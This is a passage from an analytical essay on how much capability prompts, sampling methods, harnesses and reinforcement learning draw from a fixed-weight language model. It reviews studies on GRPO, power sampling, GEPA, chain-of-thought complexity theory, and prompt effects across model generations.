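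Software companies give some idea of what employers will pay. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. That allowance is nearly a third of the $960 an engineer costs for an eight-hour day at the $120 an hour in METR's comparison. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, an average of about 700 million each, though most of those were probably input.

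A shortage of chips may also limit large budgets. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could supply from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it counts tokens from models of unknown and changing size. By November, Epoch AI had found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, still well below the estimated growth in demand.

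If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects access to frontier models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller models. Those users wouldn't necessarily get worse results than today, since new small models have quickly been catching up with older large ones. The shortage would most affect techniques that need millions of tokens per task, because their users would be competing with everyone else for the same chips.

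## Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Today's reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. This training is an alternative to improving a model through prompts, harnesses and extra attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes the model use its existing ones more reliably. If it does only the latter, some of the gains should be available without the training.

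### How the training works

The model gets a problem and writes several answers, say eight. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group. In GRPO, the algorithm that most of these studies use, answer i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where rᵢ is its reward. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely, then moves on to other problems.

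If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would find a right answer in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight. This makes it plausible that the training mostly strengthens what the model can already do occasionally. It isn't proof, because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easier problems may also help with harder ones.

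### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea by giving models many attempts before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. They also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures.

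The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.02. Training raises the first to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But the trained model can never exceed 50%, however many attempts it gets, and the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts.

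A crossing therefore shows that the model lost some coverage in training. Training may still have let it solve new problems, because the curve gives only the total. A model that gained ten problems and lost twelve would produce the same crossing as one that gained none and lost two. Yue and colleagues list the individual problems for AIME24. The 7B base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model lost four and gained one.

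They also followed one 7B model through training and tested it on 821 problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful learning happened by step 150, when coverage had hardly fallen. After that, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new problems, while coverage fell by more than 4 points. Much of the narrowing therefore came from training too long on the same 2,000 problems. At the earlier stage, the trained model's coverage hadn't always fallen below the base model's, even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six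 left the model with slightly higher coverage at 256 attempts than the base model's 96.2%.

The single-attempt gains may be somewhat inflated. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, to keep the prompts the same, and report that these models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers as a result. A few examples in the prompt might have fixed some of these answers without training.

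### Lucky guesses

Large numbers of attempts reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

Lucky guesses also favour the base model, because its answers vary more. A base model that makes varied errors sometimes reaches the right answer by chance, which can't happen when a trained model gives the same wrong answer every time. Guessing could therefore produce a crossing even if the base model had no ability that the trained model lacked.

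To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally get right without working. Of the six remaining hard problems they could judge, the base model had a valid chain for five and the trained model for four. The two models' curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

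Given these checks, luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the AIME sample is tiny. The method also does not always favour the base model. A 7B model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. If reinforcement learning had added as much, the same test should have detected it.

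### Getting a similar gain by sampling

If training only makes a model's better answers more likely, it should be possible to imitate the effect without changing the weights. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this with a method called power sampling. A model assigns a probability p(x) to every complete answer x, and power sampling aims to draw answers in proportion to p(x)⁴, which favours answers that were already likely.

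Most software has a simpler setting, low temperature, that does something similar one token at a time, but it can give quite different results. Suppose a model has three possible answers, one starting with "First" that has probability 0.4 and two starting with "Let" that have probability 0.3 each. With an exponent of 4, low temperature compares the opening words, 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴, and picks "Let" 84% of the time. Power sampling compares whole answers, 0.4⁴ against 0.3⁴ and 0.3⁴, and picks the "First" answer 61% of the time. Power sampling can therefore avoid an opening that is likely overall but leads only to less likely answers.

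Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old text x with the new text x′ and keeps the new one with probability

   the smaller of 1 and [p(x′)⁴ × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)⁴ × q(x′ | x)]

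   where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. This term corrects for the fact that some rewrites come up more often than others.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

The method uses no verifier and no examples. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems:

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
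|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling gave the two Qwen models about 87% of the gain from GRPO training. Low temperature alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B two-thirds of that gain, which suggests that part of what training appears to add is just less randomness. Power sampling also beat GRPO on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but this is less impressive because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. The GRPO run with Phi, a Microsoft model, seems to have failed outright, since it added almost nothing in mathematics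 and lowered the programming score. Beating it is therefore little evidence of how power sampling compares with well-run training.

Power sampling also kept the variety in the model's answers. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat the model trained with reinforcement learning whenever more than one attempt was allowed. With many attempts, it matched the base model in the share of problems solved at least once.

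However, power sampling has only matched a small training run of the kind academics can afford. The trained model averaged 671 tokens per answer, against 600 for the base model, so this training hardly lengthened its reasoning. The training that produced o1 and its successors taught them to use chains of reasoning many times longer, and it is unclear whether any way of sampling from a base model could match those larger training runs.

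### Evolved prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares the same kind of training with better prompts. The paper's program runs a system on a few tasks and gives a language model the transcripts, the scores and written feedback such as error messages. The model uses these to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better, the program adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to improve from those with the best score on at least one task, so that it doesn't keep revising a single early success.

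With Qwen3 8B, the results were:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

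On average GEPA added 9.6 points and GRPO 3.7. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100.

Evolved prompts easily beat training on the search tasks, where the starting prompt for the second search was a single line telling the model to produce a query. The evolved prompt explained that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and that the second should look for the missing part instead of rephrasing the question. A careful engineer might have written such guidance. Training won on AIME-2025, where there is little to explain about the task.

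GEPA also used information about why an attempt had failed, whereas GRPO used only one number per attempt. Some of GEPA's advantage therefore comes from richer feedback, and a training method that used the same feedback might do better. The GRPO runs may also have stopped too early, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. They did check whether training only a small set of added weights, as in their main runs, had handicapped GRPO, and training all the weights gave a similar result.

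Unlike power sampling, an evolved prompt adds little computation to each answer beyond processing the prompt itself. It can also work on other models. Prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on that model directly. But these are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the prompts helped the model answer questions it couldn't have answered before, even with repeated attempts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with criminal charges, an optimised harness mostly turned occasional successes into regular ones, which is what Yue and colleagues say reinforcement learning does.

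### Evidence that training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or training on tasks with many steps, might break the pattern. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) soon reported that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. Simply continuing the same run is not enough, however. A related paper, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes one extended run in which programming scores suddenly collapsed and others that stopped improving. The remedy was to restart the optimiser and reset the earlier copy of the model that training uses as a reference, so that the new version could move further from it. Yue and colleagues' experiment ran for 450 steps, so it is a poor guide to what a long, carefully managed run can do.

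*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of totals. At each stage of training, it retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them, including some from a benchmark outside the training data, but it became unable to solve a growing number of others that it could solve before. On this account, the total solved can fall even while the model gains new abilities.

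Part of that gain could be chance. A problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training. A fair comparison would give the base model a second set of attempts. Another result from the same paper avoids this flaw. When the algorithm learned only from the hardest group of problems, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

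The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both its single-attempt score and its coverage at 32 attempts. When the model had first trained on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly raised the single-attempt score. But 32 attempts is not many, and some of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only at higher numbers of attempts.

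Other tests from 2026 still found that the trained model does better on a single attempt but the base model solves more problems over many. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the loss as a fault in current training methods that better ones could repair, which would leave open whether training can add new abilities.

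Researchers don't always agree on what would count against the view that reinforcement learning only draws out what a model already knows. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B saved during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Coverage on GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, which is fair for the 94.5%, but the 2.4-point rise is what one would expect if training had added something. Coverage can't test the view that training adds no knowledge if both a rise and a fall are taken to support it.

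### Agents

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks with many steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must find the director first. Each model had 64 attempts at 100 questions of each kind, with up to five searches per attempt:

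| Type of question | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues emphasise the last row, but a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about one time in five. Combining the two kinds of search question gives 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 25. This is suggestive evidence of a small expansion, from only 200 training questions.

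Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a clearer effect with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of task. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. Their lead depended on how many turns they had in each attempt, however. These are the shares of tasks that the 8B model solved in at least one of eight attempts:

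| Task | Quarter of the turns: base | Quarter of the turns: trained | All turns: base | All turns: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (a grid game) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Using software tools | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Database queries | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the 4B model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next moves. The trained model made the better move in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of game situations. After an inserted mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, which helps only if there are turns left. Varying the turn limit during training largely removed the agent's weakness when it had few turns.

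This result makes the distinction between eliciting a capability and creating one look rather arbitrary. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task in 35% of attempts, even though it could already do every step before training. Zhai and colleagues explain their result similarly, as a shift towards strategies that the base model already had.

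### What each answer would mean for elicitation

If training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, a good deal of unused ability remains in fixed weights. In Yue and colleagues' experiments on new problems, the share that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts was more than 40 points higher than the share that any trained model solved in a single attempt. Picking out those correct answers requires a reliable verifier, though, and methods without one have achieved much less.

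They also cost more per use. By Karan and Du's formula, power sampling multiplies the number of tokens by

rewrites per block × answer length / (4 × block length) = 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) ≈ 8.8

At that rate, a training run with the same benefit recovers its cost once the total spent on ordinary answers reaches about an eighth of that cost. The multiple also grows with answer length. With the same settings, it would be about 260 for a 20,000-token chain of thought, so the method is least practical for the long reasoning that current models rely on.

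If training adds new abilities, better prompts and harnesses can close the gap only up to a limit set by the weights, and raising that limit takes another training run. Current evidence suggests that training both makes existing abilities more reliable and adds new ones. Short runs on mathematics mostly improve reliability, while longer runs, harder problems and tasks with many steps seem to bring some new problems within reach. Agents matter most for forecasts, and a harness can provide some of the error recovery that training would teach them, by retrying failed commands or returning to an earlier state. None of these studies directly compared such a harness with training in error recovery.

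The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. AI companies train far larger models, so their reinforcement learning may add more than these experiments found, or less if larger base models can already do more. Settling this would require comparing a frontier base model with its trained version, giving both the same tools and a large budget.

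## Theory of what extra steps add to a fixed model

The experiments so far measure how much extra steps helped particular models. Theorists ask what a network of a given design could compute with the best possible weights, both with and without extra steps. Their results help explain why some gains from a chain of thought or a harness are hard to train into a model.

### Following a chain of pointers

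Suppose a prompt lists numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. Box 4 contains 9, box 9 contains 2, box 2 contains 7, and box 7 contains 5. The model has to work out which box it reaches after following four pointers from box 4.

The model is a transformer, so it computes in layers. For each token, a layer combines the results the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. A model with 30 layers therefore gets 30 rounds of computation before it has to output a token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a circuit that gets wider as the prompt grows but never deeper.

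Thirty rounds can cover more than 30 pointers. In the first round, the entry for box 4 can fetch the contents of box 9, which takes it two pointers ahead. If every other entry does the same, the second round takes it four pointers ahead and the third takes it eight. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that log₂ k + 2 layers (rounding the logarithm down) are enough to follow k pointers in a text version of this puzzle. Small models they trained on it behaved much as predicted. Models with four layers could follow up to 4 pointers, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16.

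With a chain of thought, the number of layers no longer limits how many pointers the model can follow. The model writes "9", the software adds it to the input, and the next pass starts again from the first layer. That pass only has to look up box 9 and write "2". The written numbers serve as working memory and use one token per pointer. Sanford and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model can't do it with fewer tokens unless it is very wide.

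He and colleagues measured the limit on a harder task, in which models had to work out the combined effect of a series of moves on an object with 60 possible positions. Without a chain of thought, models with two layers kept track of about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Four-layer models that wrote down the position after every move were right on every series tested, up to 128 moves. Replacing the written positions with filler reduced accuracy to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

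### From no steps to many

The limit is usually described with TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size (growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length) can solve. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that each take any number of inputs. A transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

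Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps:

| Steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks the moves above |
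| About n² | Decide whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last three rows assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the second, third and fourth rows correspond to roughly 10, 1,000 and a million steps. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical.

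Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result, that any circuit with T gates can be simulated by a fixed-depth transformer that writes about T tokens, one for each gate's output. To compute "(not A) and B", the model first writes the value of "not A", then reads that value and B to write the final answer. Attention fetches the two inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output.

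This also explains why the row of dots failed in Wei and colleagues' experiment. A dot adds another position to the input, but it doesn't carry an intermediate result into the next pass.

Li and colleagues trained small models to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. The models learned the task with a chain of thought, but without one they mostly scored about 20%, which is chance. To test whether the chain helped only by providing more training data, the researchers gave other models the intermediate results as training targets but didn't let them write the results down and read them back. Those models still couldn't solve the task well.

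### Which claims rest on unproved assumptions

A transformer that answers at once provably stays inside TC0, and T steps can provably simulate T gates. But nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so Merrill and Sabharwal's claim that long chains add power depends on standard conjectures. For about n steps, the conjecture is that TC0 doesn't contain all of NC1, a class that includes the five-item problem.

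Li and colleagues show that, without a chain of thought, a transformer that uses numbers of constant precision can't go beyond AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture, because mathematicians have long known that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. With a chain of thought, the model can solve this problem by writing a running "odd" or "even" after each digit.

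Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, also avoid conjectures. They use a chain of lookups in which each lookup depends on part of the question at the very end of the prompt, so earlier positions can't prepare shortcuts as they do with the boxes. A model with L layers fails at L such lookups if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d their size, p the number of bits per number and n the prompt length. A one-layer model with a chain of thought can solve the same task at a small size.

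The theorem matters in principle, but it rules out no model in use. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and any real transformer is far above that. Most results in this field are likewise of little use for predicting how a particular model will handle a particular prompt, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit.

### A harness around a simple lookup

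A harness can provide the extra steps by calling the model many times. Gai, Block and Risteski prove in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026) that, in one setting, a model trained on records of those calls still needs the harness.

In their example, the map of one-way streets, the model only looks up in a table whether a street leads directly from one place to another. The harness keeps a list of the places it has reached, queries the model about streets leading out of the newest ones, adds any new places it finds, and repeats until there are none. It needs at most N² calls for N places, so a map of 1,000 places takes up to a million calls, but only a few thousand bits of memory.

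The "student" is a fixed-depth transformer that has to decide from the whole map whether a route exists, after writing at most

c × log₂(n + 1)

tokens, rounded up, where n is the length of the input and c is any fixed whole number. Gai and colleagues prove that no such student can be right on every map, assuming that TC0 does not contain NL. NL is the class of problems that a computer could solve with very little memory (proportional to log n) if it always guessed the right next move. Simple circuits can translate every problem in NL into a question about routes on a map. A student that always answered such questions correctly would therefore put all of NL inside TC0, which complexity theorists widely believe to be false.

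A short chain of thought doesn't help the model, because there are few possible short chains and a shallow circuit could check them all in parallel. If each token could only be 0 or 1, 20 tokens would allow about a million chains, but 1,000 tokens would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many to check this way.

A map of 1,000 places takes about a million bits to write down, so with c = 1 the student gets about 20 tokens. Current reasoning models write thousands. If the student's chain could grow with the square of the input length, it could find the route itself, by Merrill and Sabharwal's result. The theorem therefore concerns the difference between many dependent steps and few more than the difference between harnesses and models. It also reveals little about how clever the model inside the harness is, since ordinary search code does nearly all the computation in this example.

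### Students that copy a harnessed teacher

Gai and colleagues also ran experiments in which the "teacher" was a small model inside a harness and the student was trained on the teacher's records. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target. In one harness, a verifier estimated the chance V of finishing the puzzle before and after each move, and the harness took the move back with probability

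the larger of ε and 1 − V(after) / V(before)

where ε is a small minimum. If a move cut the chance from 80% to 20%, the harness would undo it three times out of four. Another harness ran A* search, a standard method for finding short routes, and used the model to pick the two most promising moves at each point.

With A* search, the teacher solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Students of the same size performed well below their teachers in both harnesses. Those fine-tuned from the teacher's model performed about as well as that model had at the start, and those trained from scratch did worse. Twenty times as many records and longer training barely helped.

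Larger students did better. With the backtracking harness on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the teacher. With A* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 points to 13 as the student grew, but no student matched the teacher.

A longer chain of steps also helped in a separate test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. A model trained to write only the first few steps before answering did far worse than the same model in a harness. It caught up once it wrote 19 or 20 steps, nearly the whole solution.

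The theorem doesn't directly explain these results. The Sokoban students wrote out entire search records, so they weren't limited to very short chains. Several teachers also had help that their students lacked. The arithmetic harness compared every proposed step with the correct one. One version of the backtracking verifier let the model finish each puzzle 1,000 times to estimate its chances, while the student had no verifier at test time. Part of the gap therefore comes from losing this information rather than from being unable to represent the search.

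The test on competition mathematics is fairer in this respect, because its harness had no verifier. The harness prompted Qwen3-1.7B to write several solutions and then combine them in stages. The teacher, which was the model with this harness, scored 43.6% using 85 calls per problem. The student, a model of the same size that wrote the whole process in one go, levelled off near 36%. The model alone scored about 31%.

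Fine-tuning more of the student's weights added only about 2 points, while a larger, 4-billion-parameter student outscored the teacher. This fits the theory that students need more capacity. But the larger model may also be better at mathematics, so its score doesn't prove that it learned to do what the harness did.

### Where a harness keeps its place

If the conjecture about NL is right, a model of the same size that answers briefly can't learn to reproduce some of the gains from a harness. Training can still make each call more reliable or teach the model to write a longer chain of thought, which moves the steps from the harness into the model's own output. Gains measured against a plain prompt may shrink as models learn to work at length by default, but the extra computation would still be needed.

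A single chain also must fit in the context window. Gai and colleagues tried the same kind of harness on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs. Versions with 5 to 7 calls gave no clear gain, but one with 40 calls did. Its full record was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window. A harness can spread such work over many calls and pass on only the useful parts. I think this practical limit is at least as good a reason as the theorem to expect harnesses to remain useful on long tasks.

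### Missing skills and missing facts

The theorems about chains of thought show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In theory, a single pass could solve one version of the moves task in He et al. at any length, but the models they trained without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the 128-move series right.

Their test of Qwen3-32B shows the same thing in a large model. Without a chain, it scored at most 3% on series of just four moves, although a four-layer network trained for the task could track about 30. Lack of depth can't be the reason, especially as the model did equally badly on versions that one pass can solve in theory. A chain gives a model room for the steps but doesn't ensure that it carries them out correctly. Even with its full chain, Qwen3-32B scored only 62% on four moves and 29% on eight.

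Extra steps also can't supply a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the weights. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, the text grows by the rule

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

where x is the prompt, fᵏ(x) is the text after k steps, f picks the next token, and the dot means "followed by". Nothing from outside enters at any step. Real models add some randomness when they choose tokens, but that produces guesses, not evidence.

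If the prompt doesn't say that box 7 contains 5, a model cannot work this out, however many tokens it writes. A tool that opens the box solves the problem in one step. A verifier can also help by rejecting wrong guesses, but it is then the source of the missing information, and its errors limit the accuracy of the result.

Very long reasoning can help with a mathematics problem because the statement usually contains everything needed, and the model has to work out what follows from it. Extra steps can also help a model recall something it learned in training. But an agent repairing a company's private software has to read the files, and the junior-banker agents did better once someone explained the profession's conventions. A harness can therefore give a model with fixed weights both more steps in which to use what it already has and access to facts it doesn't have.

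## Repeated tests across model generations

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting more than tripled the score of Google's largest model on grade-school mathematics. If the same prompt does little for a model from 2025, that particular technique adds less on the newer model, but all techniques together may still add as much, including those nobody had thought of when the older model came out.

In the notation used earlier, the gain from one technique h on a model with weights w is

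gain from h = S(w, h) − S(w, plain prompt)

and the total gain from elicitation is

total gain = E(w, T, B) − S(w, plain prompt)

Suppose an old model scores 40% with a plain prompt, 60% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 62% with the best method. A new model scores 70% with a plain prompt, 70% with the same chain-of-thought prompt and 90% with the best method. The gain from the chain-of-thought prompt has fallen from 20 points to zero, but the total gain has only fallen from 22 points to 20. Most repeated tests follow a single technique, so they are evidence only about how the gain from that technique changes.

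### "Think step by step" in 2025

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without thinking, and another told it to think step by step.

Among the five models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most from the step-by-step prompt (13.5%), followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7%). GPT-4o-mini gained the least, at 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. Among the three reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. The prompt also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer.

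As in Sprague and colleagues' tests, the baseline was an instruction to answer immediately. Many recent models wrote out some reasoning even without an instruction, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models for it had little effect. The reasoning models probably reasoned privately under both prompts, which would explain why the choice of prompt hardly mattered for them. The study therefore shows that asking for reasoning has become much less useful, but it does not show that reasoning itself has become less useful.

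The prompt also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%, even though its average accuracy rose. Under this strict standard, a small drop in accuracy on a question can have a large effect. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99.9% of the time has a 98% chance of getting it right in all 25 trials, but at 97% accuracy the chance is 47%.

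### A stricter prompt that stopped helping

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. The most elaborate, which Khan calls "Sculpting", tells the model to act as a mathematical reasoning engine, use only the numbers given and avoid common sense.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 94.0% |
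| Think step by step | 91% | 93% | 96.4% |
| Sculpting | 93% | 97% | 94.0% |

Sculpting was the best prompt for the two older models but did no better than the bare question for GPT-5, a reversal that Khan calls the "Prompting Inversion". In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's one-year-old phone, which in ordinary English means it is two years old. Following Sculpting's rule against using common sense, GPT-5 added two years to one and got three.

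The evidence for a reversal is weak. Khan tested the older models on only 100 problems, and on GPT-4o Sculpting solved four more than the simpler prompt. Even if Sculpting solved every problem the simpler prompt did, plus those four, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation for the GPT-5 result, which rests on 1,317 problems, but it's unclear which model Khan tested. The identifier he gives is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

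GSM8K was also nearly saturated. GPT-5 got 94% right from the bare question, so no prompt could have added more than 6 points. It helps to look at the share of errors that "think step by step" removed:

| Model | Errors, question only | Errors, step by step | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 of 100 | 9 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 100 | 7 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 79 of 1,317 | 48 | 39% |

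The prompt's gain in points halved, but it still removed about two-fifths of the errors. Some of this improvement may come from scoring, because Khan's program took the last number in any response without a marked answer, and the step-by-step prompt also asked for a clear final answer. Even so, a technique can seem less effective on a saturated benchmark just because few errors remain.

### The same prompts in three model families

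Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tried four techniques on an older and a newer model from each of three families. The task was to write Python functions that passed a set of tests. The table shows how many more of 195 functions each model solved than with a plain prompt, averaged over three runs, for three of the techniques:

| Model | Two solved examples | Think step by step | Right and wrong explanations |
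|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompts change differently across generations in each model family. Solved examples lost most of their benefit from the older GPT model to the newer one. The step-by-step instruction helped the older Mistral model but hurt the newer one, and both Qwen models did slightly worse with it.

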